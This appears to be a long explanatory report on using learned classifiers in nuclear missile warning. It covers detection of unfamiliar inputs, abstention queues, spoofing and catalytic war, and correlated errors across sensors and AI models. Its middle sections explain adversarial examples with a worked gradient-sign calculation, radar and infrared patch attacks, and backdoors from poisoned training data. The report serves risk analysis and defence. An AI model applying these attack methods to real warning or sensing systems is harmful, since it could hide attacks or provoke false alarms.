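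In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of a 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues proved that no algorithm trained only on familiar data can approach the best possible detector for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, however much data it gets. The clearest obstacle is overlap between the two kinds of input. If the early flight of an orbital missile looks exactly like a satellite launch, a detector that sees only that part of the flight can't tell them apart. Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be impossible even without overlap.

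Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened that result but also found conditions under which detection is possible. The simplest is a known minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A detector can then accept any input closer than that distance to a training example and flag the rest. It will catch every unfamiliar input, and will flag fewer familiar ones by mistake as training examples accumulate. But a state that designs a new missile has no reason to keep it that distance from familiar inputs, and may want it to look like something harmless.

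Li and colleagues argue that the common methods fail because they measure the wrong quantity, not because of any particular formula. A confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose, and a distance score measures whether the input's features look unusual. Neither measures how likely it is that the input came from a different distribution from the training data.

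One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to train the classifier on an extra class called "other". Li and colleagues tried this with a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but had trouble doing so with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups. Performance improved with model size, but slowly. A missile classifier whose "other" class contained falling debris and damaged images might have the same trouble recognising a new glide weapon as "other".

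Their criticism is persuasive for objects that resemble the known classes, but detectors do much better on things that are plainly different. A common measure is the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing would give 50%. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, compared 18 detectors on three standard image networks. The best score on each network was 93% to 96% for very different images but only 78% to 80% for similar ones. Adding their own method improved every detector on similar images, but the best result was still below 82%. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports 84% on one collection of similar images for a detector that also uses language.

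Even these figures can be too optimistic for detectors fitted to examples of unfamiliar data. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted a detector to images from the same outside collection they then tested it on, and it scored 94.5%. When they left that whole collection out of the fitting, the score fell to 74.7%, below the 80.8% from a formula that needed no fitting, because the detector had mostly learned to recognise the collection. On a larger benchmark, the fitted detector kept a small advantage, but most of its apparent gain again disappeared. A warning detector tuned on last year's decoys could score very well in tests for the same reason.

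A more accurate classifier is not always better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) found that accuracy and detection improved together for radar images, in a test with seven known types of military target and three unknown ones. But Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same image network and found that detection improved with accuracy only up to the accuracy of the standard version. Beyond that, detection got slightly worse as accuracy rose, and no detector was best for every version.

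It is hard to say how these numbers apply to missile warning. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, notes that detection in remote sensing has received relatively little attention. Corrupted data from a failing sensor would probably look very different from normal tracks, so a detector has a good chance of flagging it. A new missile is more likely to resemble the old ones. In a massive attack with well-known missiles, each track might look familiar. Only the number of tracks would be new, and a detector that examines tracks one at a time can't detect that.

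### After the abstention

*Learning with Rejection* gives examples of fields where abstaining often does little harm. A doctor can order another test, and an automated telephone system can pass a caller to a person. In missile warning, abstaining uses up minutes, and how much those minutes matter depends on what happens after the classifier abstains.

A person who receives the case may have information that the classifier lacks. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, an inference that no infrared classifier could have made. But the crew will get the hardest tracks, often with only the data the software had. Geifman and El-Yaniv imagine a self-driving car that alerts its driver, who they hope is awake, when it can't determine what to do.

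Waiting for another sensor is better if its data can arrive in time. A second satellite with a different view might help within seconds, but radar data may arrive too late for a president who is considering launching before the missiles land. The delay does little harm if the president is willing to wait until then.

If neither a person nor a sensor determines in time whether there is an attack, the system uses a default answer. The abstention can then become a false negative if the default is "no attack" or a false positive if it is "attack".

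### Too many abstentions at once

The average abstention rate is a poor predictor of the crew's workload in an emergency. At the Space Force's 6,500 tracks a month, or about nine an hour, a classifier that abstains on 5% of them would refer one to the crew roughly every two hours. If each takes three minutes to examine, the referrals would add little to the crew's work.

Now suppose a war starts, with smoke, jamming and a new type of missile. The system picks up 200 tracks in ten minutes and abstains on 40% of them, leaving the crew 80 to examine. At three minutes per track, that would take one person four hours, or ten people 24 minutes. Abstentions cluster because whatever makes one track unfamiliar, such as a new rocket motor or smoke over a region, is likely to affect many others at the same time. The crew is also busiest then, with commanders asking for an assessment.

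A long queue makes each further abstention more harmful, because the track may wait until the answer is useless. If the penalty for abstaining in the earlier example rises from 0.2 to above 0.5, a classifier following Chow's rule will stop abstaining and give a verdict on every track, just when its verdicts are least reliable. If engineers keep the penalty fixed instead, the software will go on referring tracks that nobody has time to examine. The crew could partly avoid this by examining similar tracks together, since one explanation might cover dozens of them.

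An attacker could cause such a queue on purpose. Making a classifier decline to classify an input could be easier than fooling it into a particular wrong answer, which may require detailed knowledge of the classifier. Unusual flares, decoys or bursts of jamming might be enough. The attacker can then hide a real missile among the unexamined tracks if they default to "no attack", or provoke a false alarm if they default to "attack". Causing queues repeatedly in peacetime might also persuade the crew to loosen the detector's threshold, so that it would flag fewer inputs during an attack.

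### A visible error instead of a hidden one

Abstention can still help. If a filter gives the new missile in the example a score of 0.01 and drops it, the crew has no sign that anything went wrong. Somebody may look at the track if the software marks it "not recognised" instead. Abstention could also prevent false alarms. A message that the signals matched nothing in the archive would have given Petrov one more reason to doubt the 1983 alarm.

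Abstentions also make some of the risk easier to measure. To count errors, engineers have to find out what each object was, but they can count abstentions the same day. Luo and colleagues argue that engineers can't tell from one strange input whether conditions have changed or a rare event has occurred. A rise in the abstention rate from 5% to 15% over several hundred tracks is much harder to explain as chance. Such a rise could mean that engineers can no longer rely on earlier test results. A steady rate wouldn't prove that nothing had changed, though, because detectors miss many inputs that resemble the known classes.

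Judging whether a crew could cope with abstentions requires more than the average rate. It would be more informative for developers to report the largest number of abstentions in any ten minutes of a realistic exercise, and how many of those the crew resolved before a decision was due.

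## Deliberate deception of classifiers and war provoked by a third party

An input may be unfamiliar because someone has designed it to make a classifier fail. Spoofing means feeding a sensor or warning system false signals or data. An attacker could use spoofing to hide a real attack, but a state or group could also use it to convince a country that it is under attack when it isn't.

### Four routes to a false alarm

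The oldest way to deceive a warning system is to imitate a real signature. On the night before the Normandy landings in June 1944, British bombers dropped strips of metal foil in a careful pattern so that German radar would show a fleet heading for another part of the coast. Electronic jammers can now do something similar by intercepting a radar's pulse, modifying it and sending it back, so that the radar detects targets that don't exist (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*). The false echo has the properties of a real one, so it can fool a written rule as easily as a learned classifier.

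Simple radars are fairly easy to spoof. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes MadRadar, a system that estimates the settings of an unknown vehicle radar in real time and can then add false objects, hide real ones or shift their apparent positions. Missile-warning radars are far more powerful and complex, so they are presumably much harder to fool.

An attacker can also break into the data link between the sensors and the people who read the warning. This threat has existed since militaries began signalling by wire and radio. It doesn't depend on how the software classifies tracks, because the attacker can insert false data after that step. In November 1979, a test scenario accidentally entered NORAD's live display and caused an alarm, which suggests what such an attack could do.

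The other two routes exist mainly because the rule is learned. An adversarial example is an input altered, often in ways that a person wouldn't notice, to make a classifier get it wrong. Written rules have a cruder version of this weakness. An opponent who knew that a filter dropped everything slower than 1.5 kilometres per second could fly at 1.4. An engineer can see that gap by reading the rule, but the gaps in a neural network are spread over thousands of small dependencies that nobody wrote down.

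Data poisoning means corrupting the examples from which a classifier learns. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that poisoned data and tampered code can plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an attacker can use later. It does not report a test of this on a warning system. A rival may already control part of the training data, because states learn to recognise each other's missiles by recording test launches. A rival that stages tests could also mislead intelligence analysts who write rules by hand, but the analysts may ask whether a test looks staged.

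| Route | What the attacker changes | Does it depend on a learned rule? | Main obstacle for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a signature | The heat or echo that reaches the sensor | No | Producing a realistic signal in the right place |
| Adversarial example | Small details of a scene, signal or image | Mostly | Knowing the model, or having a similar one |
| Data poisoning | The examples used in training | Yes | Getting at the data before training |
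| Breaking into the data link | Messages between sensors and commanders | No | Other links that still carry true data |

It is hard to say in general whether creating a false alarm is easier than hiding an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that blocking a message may be easier than forging one that passes an authenticity check. But with physical sensors such as radar, faking a signal may be easier than suppressing one perfectly.

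### A small change in the worst direction

During training, a program keeps the examples fixed and changes the weights to reduce the loss. An adversarial attack reverses this. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the loss. The simplest version is

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image and L is the loss for the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL is how quickly the loss would rise as each pixel became brighter. The sign function keeps only the sign of each of these rates, and ε is the small amount by which every pixel changes.

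Suppose a classifier gives an image of a harmless cloud a sum of −3, which the logistic function turns into a missile score of 0.05. The image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and each pixel has a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.05 and darkens the others by the same amount. Each change adds 0.0005 to the sum, so the 10,000 changes add 5. The sum becomes 2 and the missile score rises to 0.88.

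Random noise of the same size would hardly matter. About half of the changes would raise the sum and half would lower it, so the total would typically change by only about 0.05. A classifier can therefore handle a noisy sensor well and still fail on a deliberately altered image that looks almost the same as the original to a person. Szegedy and colleagues first showed that changes too small for people to see could make neural networks give wrong labels with high confidence, as Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) recount in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*.

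The attacker needs the model's weights to calculate the gradient exactly. Researchers call an attack that uses the weights a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and often trains a substitute model, finds an input that fools it, and hopes that the same input will fool the real model.

A classifier's ordinary error rate is a poor guide to how it performs against either kind of attack. If it misclassifies one natural image in a million, such an image will rarely turn up by accident, but an attacker can search for one. The zero-failure bound also stops being useful, because even three million correct verdicts on ordinary tracks wouldn't show how the classifier treats a track designed to fool it.

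An attacker can change pixels directly only with access to the image after the sensor has recorded it. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) observes that an intruder with such network access could probably do something more destructive than add faint noise to pictures. In a warning system, the intruder could forge the alert. Adversarial examples would matter more if an attacker could create them from outside the network, by changing the scene or the signal.

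### Tests on radar and infrared classifiers

Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, tested an attack on a program that finds ships in radar images. They subtracted a faint pattern from part of each image, which raised false alarms from 0.043 to 1.021 per image and the share of ships missed from 4% to 41%.

Zhang and colleagues had full knowledge of the model and used the ships' true positions to place the patterns. The test was entirely digital and used 100 images. They think a jammer could create the pattern by adding signals to the radar's echoes, but they haven't tried it.

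Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, used simulations to test whether metal reflectors on and around military vehicles would make radar classifiers misidentify the vehicles. Without reflectors, the main classifier was 99.6% accurate. The attacker had the classifier in every row below, but the rows differ in how much the attacker knew about where the radar would be.

| Simulated reflectors | Attacker's knowledge of the viewing angle | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
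|---|---|---|
| Four, placed at random | None | 7.4% |
| Four, in calculated positions | None | 69.1% |
| Eight, in calculated positions | None | 82.2% |
| One, in a calculated position | Known to within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| One, in a calculated position | Known exactly | Up to 99.2% |

The low figure for random placement shows that the attack depended on the model's particular weaknesses rather than on clutter. Keeping the model secret gave uneven protection, since reflectors calculated for one model fooled a different one 76.9% of the time in one pairing, but most other combinations worked less well. Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has yet physically demonstrated such an attack on imaging radar.

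Xing and colleagues, who work at China's National University of Defense Technology, attacked networks that recognise jamming. They had no access to these networks, so they used substitutes, and tested 72 combinations of substitute and attacked network. On average, their method succeeded about 10% more often than the best earlier one. They, too, tested it only in simulation, where the altered jamming signals still produced false targets at full strength. If this worked in practice, an attacker could create a false target by jamming and alter the signal to stop software from recognising the deception.

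Infrared attacks are complicated by the spread of heat, which *AdvDyn* (2026) explains blurs a pattern's sharp edges and lets the pattern drift over time. To address this, it uses a 6-by-4 array of panels that change how strongly they emit infrared light without changing temperature. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) used shaped patches to hide people from infrared detectors in both digital and physical tests. It also notes that earlier studies measured success inconsistently, which makes their rates hard to compare.

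These infrared attacks cause misses, not false alarms. *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (2021) describes an attack that is closer to causing a false alarm. It uses a patterned cube designed to make a satellite's software report cloud over clear ground. The attack assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the model, which was realistic because the model's details had been published. The paper reports little real-world testing.

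### From the computer to the desert

Three groups have printed patterns and photographed them from above, with very different results. Du and colleagues put patches on or around real cars and filmed them from a drone and a tall building. The detector's scores for three cars fell from above 0.9 to between 0.29 and 0.40, below the 0.5 threshold for reporting a car. They had complete knowledge of the detector and had designed the patches using pictures of the same street and car park.

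Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, had no such rehearsal. In digital tests, their patches caused many false detections and hid some real objects. They then printed patches, put them on the roof of a Jeep and beside its route through the California desert, and filmed 22 sequences, mostly from about 120 metres up. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended, though the same printed patches did cause false detections in close-up phone pictures. In a further digital test, shrinking a patch by about a tenth removed its effect.

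In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) stuck printed patches on model vehicles and had no success in 21 trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, which is above the 12.1% their simulation had predicted. They warn against applying the result to full-size vehicles outdoors. In the simulation, the success rate against one machine learning model fell from 69% at altitudes of 19 to 30 metres to 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

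They also found that putting an ordinary sticker of the same size on the vehicle accounted for between half and nine tenths of the apparent success against object detectors. Many published success rates lack this comparison, so they may overstate what the adversarial pattern contributed.

The attack seems to work best when the attacker can practise with the right model, place and camera, which are all hard to arrange against a missile-warning satellite. An infrared satellite in geosynchronous orbit is about 36,000 kilometres away, so a fine pattern on the ground would blur into a single point. To cause a false alarm, the attacker would need a source about as bright as a rocket, and with such a source, imitating a launch might be easier than exploiting the classifier. Radar seems more exposed, because an attacker can send signals straight into the receiver.

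### Defences

Developers can add altered examples to the training data, a method called adversarial training. This helps most against the kinds of alteration they included. Hartnett and colleagues note that researchers can usually devise a defence against any particular attack, but attackers can then switch to a newer method.

Software can also try to detect deliberately altered inputs. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) tested a network whose weights are ranges of plausible values instead of fixed numbers, and flagged radar images on which its answers were uncertain. The network caught more than 80% of the altered images and wrongly flagged fewer than 20% of the normal ones. It could also locate many of the suspicious reflections, which an analyst could then check. But at the Space Force's 6,500 tracks a month, a 20% false alarm rate would mean about 1,300 mistaken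 flags.

*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) demonstrates an attack on traffic-sign recognition that existing defences could not stop, then presents a new detector with an F1-score of up to 99%. The F1-score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct.

As with missile alarms, that second share depends on the base rate. A detector that catches 99% of altered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones has an F1-score of 99% if the two are equally common. If only one input in 10,000 is altered, about 99% of its flags will be wrong. The detector was designed for this attack, so it may do worse against others.

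Other precautions don't depend on recognising an attack. Authentication codes make data on the link harder to forge by showing that a message came from the right satellite and wasn't changed on the way, but they can't show that the satellite detected a real missile. Engineers can also keep a copy of the raw data for people to inspect. In *Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems*, Osahor and Nasrabadi (2021) altered infrared images so that a detector missed targets that an expert could still recognise. A person could therefore catch such an error by looking at the original image, but only if the software passed it on.

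### The idea of catalytic war

A catalytic war is one that a third party deliberately sets off between two other states. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction and remains unchanged. In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, the strategist Herman Kahn listed it among the ways a nuclear war might begin. The main fear during the Cold War was that a small or new nuclear power would provoke an exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union, for instance by attacking one of them and letting it blame the other.

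In this form, the plot required a nuclear weapon and a way to deliver it unseen. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, acknowledges in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021) that many people considered the idea unworkable. He argues that a third party may no longer need a weapon, because it could manipulate the information nuclear states rely on.

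*Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, Johnson's summary of the article for the Modern War Institute, describes three fictional scenarios. In one, a group carries out a cyber operation against two rival states and makes each believe the other was responsible. In another, false satellite images and other data suggest that one state is moving its mobile missile launchers, and its rival strikes first. In the third, a deepfake video that hired hackers slip into a state's AI-assisted intelligence system shows a rival's commanders planning an attack.

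These scenarios mostly change what leaders believe about a rival's intentions, whereas a false missile warning can make them believe an attack has already begun. There is a modest precedent from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel said the report was fictitious, and nothing further happened. The story fooled a senior official for a while, but he only posted an angry message, which is a much smaller step than ordering a launch.

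Johnson developed the argument in the 2023 book *AI and the Bomb*. *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review from the Arms Control Association, calls it the most important book on preventing nuclear war in recent years. An article in War on the Rocks lists catalytic escalation among the new paths to nuclear conflict, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Johnson when it warns that highly capable AI could enable large-scale deception, including by third parties. But a catalytic nuclear war has never happened, so its plausibility depends on whether a plotter could complete every step.

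### What a plot would need

A plotter first needs a motive. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia would harm almost every country through fallout, the collapse of trade and possibly a colder climate, and the plotter would probably suffer too. Most governments therefore have no motive to provoke one, though a government about to lose a war or a group that welcomes destruction might. A group might also want a war between regional rivals such as India and Pakistan, and underestimate how far the damage would spread. Or a plotter might want only a border clash or a military alert and then lose control of events.

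Access is probably the hardest step for a small group, because warning networks are closely guarded and their models are secret. Johnson accepts that an attack on early-warning systems would probably be beyond less sophisticated groups, but expects AI to make such attacks easier. An attacker could partly get around the secrecy by using a substitute model, as in the radar tests, but only with data similar to the secret recordings.

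An attacker could also reach a classifier through its supplier. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2026) notes that commercial firms largely drive the development of AI, outside direct government control. It adds that their developers generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI or where new weaknesses could appear. If a firm adapted the same base model for several customers, an attacker could study a less protected version. An attacker who got into the firm might also get access to the training data before the armed forces did.

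The same article cites evidence, published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, that states and other groups have tried to use advanced AI for cyber, influence and military-related activities. This supports the claim that more groups can now attempt an intrusion, but it doesn't show that any of them could enter a missile-warning network, much less control what it reports.

The plotter then has to create a believable signal on more than one sensor. This is difficult when the sensors are physically different, because a false infrared plume would need a matching false radar track at the right time and place. Past false alarms also support the sceptics, because officers rejected the false data of November 1979 and June 1980 after comparing them with data from other sensors or command posts. An intruder would have to corrupt several links and keep the false data consistent. The forged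 attack would also have to make strategic sense. Petrov doubted the Soviet alarm of 1983 partly because it showed only five missiles.

A crisis could weaken this protection. According to Bruce Blair, NORAD could count intelligence as one of the two positive signs it needed for a high-confidence assessment. If forged intelligence supplied one sign, a plotter would have needed to fool only one type of sensor. Whether a similar rule still applies isn't public.

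A plotter might leave the sensors alone, spread forged intelligence and hope for an accidental false alarm. If the forgery persuaded leaders that the chance of an attack had risen from one in a million to one in 1,000 per half-hour, an alarm from the invented system described earlier would seem 91% likely to be real instead of 1%. The system would have about a 6% chance of raising a false alarm during a thirteen-day crisis, so the plotter couldn't depend on getting one.

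Finally, the victim has to blame the wrong state. With forged warning data this may happen automatically, because the display shows where the missiles seem to have come from. A cyberattack is harder to attribute, and Johnson argues that leaders who already expect the worst are less likely to investigate thoroughly. The accused state could still expose the plot by denying the attack through a private channel, and other software might identify the forgery. If the plot failed, both nuclear powers would look for the plotter. NORAD reproduced the fault behind its June 1980 alarm within three days. An investigation of that length could still help to punish a plotter, but it would end far too late to inform a launch decision.

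Sceptics and supporters differ partly over whether these steps are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that motive, access, a believable signal and misplaced blame each have a one-in-five chance of being in place. If they are independent, all four occur together once in 625 cases. If a crisis raises the chances of a believable signal and of misplaced blame to one in two each, all four occur together once in 100 cases. The second calculation fits Johnson's argument better, because the fear that makes leaders accept weak evidence also makes them suspect their usual rival.

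On the public evidence, a plot that makes American or Russian sensors show a false full-scale attack seems very unlikely. Such a plot is more plausible against a state with few sensors, short warning times and a hostile neighbour. Learned classifiers probably add less to this danger than easier methods such as intrusion and forged intelligence, since the published attacks on classifiers work poorly at a distance or have been tested only in simulation. The risk from poisoned data is harder to judge because a backdoor might stay hidden through years of ordinary tests, so a clean record would provide little reassurance.

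### When a true warning looks like a trick

Better knowledge of these attacks could also cause a false negative. In the earlier crisis example, an alarm is 91% likely to be real. Officers then learn that somebody may be able to forge a convincing warning. If they think the chance of such a forgery is one in 10,000 per half-hour, the probability that the alarm is real falls to 83%. If they think it is one in 1,000, the probability falls to 47%, although the sensors haven't changed.

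This doubt would make mistaken retaliation less likely, because leaders would wait for more evidence. It would also make them more likely to dismiss a real attack until warheads landed.

An attacker could deliberately create such doubt by staging a few false alarms and letting officers discover that they were forged. A state might also mistake a fault for a trick. NORAD, for example, was once prepared to suspect a trick if sensors failed during a nuclear crisis. Publishing how a warning system checks its data could reassure a rival that the system is hard to fool, but it would also show an attacker what to forge.

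## When several sensors or models make the same mistake

Warning crews dismissed several past false alarms because a second source of data didn't confirm them. A second check can catch many of the first one's errors even if it is no more accurate, but only if the two tend to fail on different occasions.

### How much a second alarm adds

Suppose two sensors each detect 99% of attacks, and each raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 half-hours without an attack. As in the earlier example, the chance that an attack begins in any half-hour is one in a million. By Bayes' rule, if we ignore the other sensor's reading, an alarm from one sensor has about a 1% chance of being real.

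If the sensors err independently, both raise a false alarm in only one half-hour in 100 million. Both detect 98% of attacks, so real double alarms outnumber false ones by about 98 to 1. A double alarm then has about a 99% chance of being real.

Now let p be each sensor's false alarm rate, and let ρ be the correlation between their false alarms, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The chance that both sensors raise a false alarm at once is

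p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the chance of a coincidence, and the second adds the chance of false alarms from a shared cause. Unless the correlation ρ is tiny, it is roughly the share of one sensor's false alarms that the other repeats.

| Correlation (ρ) | How often both sensors raise a false alarm | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Once in 5,700 years | 99% |
| 0.001 | Once in 520 years | 90% |
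| 0.01 | Once in 56 years | 49% |
| 0.1 | Once in 5.7 years | 9% |
| 1 | Once in 7 months | 1% |

A correlation of 0.1, which would seem small in most fields, makes double false alarms a thousand times as common here. It also reduces the benefit of better sensors. Cutting each sensor's false alarms tenfold would make double false alarms a hundred times rarer if the sensors erred independently, but only ten times rarer with a correlation of 0.1.

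The same formula applies to missed attacks. If a system reports an attack when either sensor detects one, it misses only the attacks that both sensors miss. That happens in one attack in 10,000 if the sensors' misses are independent, and in about one in 900 if their correlation is 0.1.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives nearly the same formula for self-driving cars. It also shows that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. In the invented example, 17 years without a double false alarm would rule out a correlation much above 0.1, but ruling out 0.01 would take about 170 years. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) similarly argues that, at very low failure rates, no experiment can justify assuming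 that separately written programs fail independently.

The case for independence therefore has to rest mostly on reasons to expect that the sensors' errors will differ.

### What physics contributes

Dual phenomenology uses two kinds of sensor that detect different physical effects, so they are less likely to make the same mistake. An infrared satellite detects the heat of a rocket's plume while the motor burns. A radar times the echoes of radio pulses from a solid object, whether or not it is hot. The sunlit clouds that set off false alarms from Soviet satellites in 1983 would not have looked like missiles on radar. In 1960, the rising moon caused a false alarm at the Thule radar, but an infrared satellite would not have detected anything like a rocket plume.

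Two sensors can share a weakness and still check each other if it causes different errors in each. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a 2017 paper, gives the example of cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Bad weather disturbs both, but may make the camera miss a real object and the lidar detect one that isn't there. A rule that requires both to agree would still reject the lidar's false object.

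Infrared and radar sensors rely on different physics, but this helps guard against shared errors only where their coverage overlaps. According to Hayes, the STRATCOM manual rates infrared and radar coverage separately and gives each a "green" rating if it covers at least 75% of a threat area. Radar coverage could therefore be green even if no radar could confirm a launch in up to a quarter of the area. US satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions provide a third kind of evidence, but only after the first warhead has gone off.

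Agreement between two kinds of sensor does not show what a rocket is for. In 1995, both could have correctly detected Norway's research rocket without showing whether it was a missile.

### How learned classifiers can come to share errors

Even if two sensors work on different principles, the programs that interpret their data may have a lot in common.

Shared training data is the most obvious reason that different classifiers might make the same mistake. Developers might train an infrared classifier and a radar classifier on recordings of the same launches. Both could then learn to classify every rocket launched from the open sea as a missile, as in the earlier barge example, and the crew would get the same false alarm from two different sensors.

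Training labels can also carry errors from one sensor to another. Labelling radar tracks by hand is slow, so a developer might label them automatically with the satellite system's classifications. If the satellite software misclassified burning debris as missiles, the radar classifier would learn to do the same, and the two would agree more often than before. Anyone who judged the system by how often its sensors agreed would mistake this for an improvement.

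Classifiers could also make the same mistake because they share a base model. Developers often adapt one large pretrained model to several tasks. If that model represents two kinds of object almost identically, classifiers built on it for different sensors may both fail to tell them apart. A shared supplier might also use the same data-cleaning code, tests and update schedule for both classifiers, so one faulty update could affect both on the same day.

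Sensors can also influence each other while they are running. When a satellite detects a possible launch, its data can be used to point a radar at that area, and the radar's software may lower its detection threshold there to find the missile sooner. If this raises the radar's false alarm rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100 during the search, double false alarms become a hundred times as common as they would be if the sensors were independent. A double alarm is then about 50% likely to be real. Engineers could also program this behavior with written rules, but a learned model may adopt it without anyone choosing it.

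The link between the sensors' errors is strongest when one fusion model combines data from both sensors into a single output, because there are no longer two outputs to compare.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers hoped for independent errors long before machine learning. In the 1970s, researchers proposed having several teams write the same program separately and choosing the output by majority vote. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the best-known test of whether errors in such programs are independent.

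Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. After each version had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight versions failed at once on two of the tests.

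Many of the shared mistakes came from difficult parts of the problem. Some students, for instance, forgot that three points can form a straight line in two different ways. The students had not copied each other, and common mistakes appeared at both universities. Knight and Leveson caution that the result might not extend to other programs. They conclude that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent errors predicts, not that it is useless.

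Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, against about 115 expected. Programs from different companies and in different languages made the same mistake of drawing a circle through three points instead of finding the smallest circle that contains them.

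Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. However, one very bad program had caused more than half of all the failures, and two better programs could outvote it. Voting could not remove the mistake about circles when most members of a group shared it, and the worst groups still failed 419 tests.

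In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by twelve models on 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the expected gain. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as those at the limits of what the problem allowed. That is worrying for warning systems, because an attack would probably produce many unusual inputs.

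### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Language models often choose the same wrong answer even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than random choice predicts. But a majority vote still fails when most of the models make the same error.

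Models from the same company or with the same base design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and base design. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared mistakes can undermine a majority vote. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. The vote probably did worse than the best model partly because weak models counted as much as strong ones.

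Errors may overlap more when the inputs are degraded. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 models on questions about text, images and other data. In an average pair, both models failed 17% of the questions that at least one of them failed. This figure rose to 49% with the most heavily corrupted inputs. Some of this rise is due to chance, since models that fail more often will share more failures. Two models that each failed half the questions independently would have an overlap of 33%.

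Other evidence supports using several models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that four models from different families gave the same wrong answer to only 6 of 198 hard science questions and none of 530 mathematics questions. Two of the six were not genuine shared errors, and in the other four the models had followed the same convention or assumption. For an analyst who uses several language models to check overnight intelligence, unanimous agreement between models from different families is therefore useful evidence, though it would be much weaker if they had all been given the same forged report.

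### How far the results apply to sensors

Language models learn from much of the same text, whereas an infrared satellite and a radar measure different things. Gottschalk and colleagues came closer to the problem of warning by training pairs of small image networks and measuring the correlation between the errors of the two networks in each pair.

| What the two networks shared | Correlation on handwritten letters | Correlation on photographs |
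|---|---|---|
| Training data and design | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Training data only | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Design only | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Neither | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Using a different design made almost no difference to how many errors the models shared, while using separate training data reduced shared errors somewhat. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) also found that image models' training data mattered more than their design. Two models with the same design but different training data shared fewer errors than two models with different designs and the same training data.

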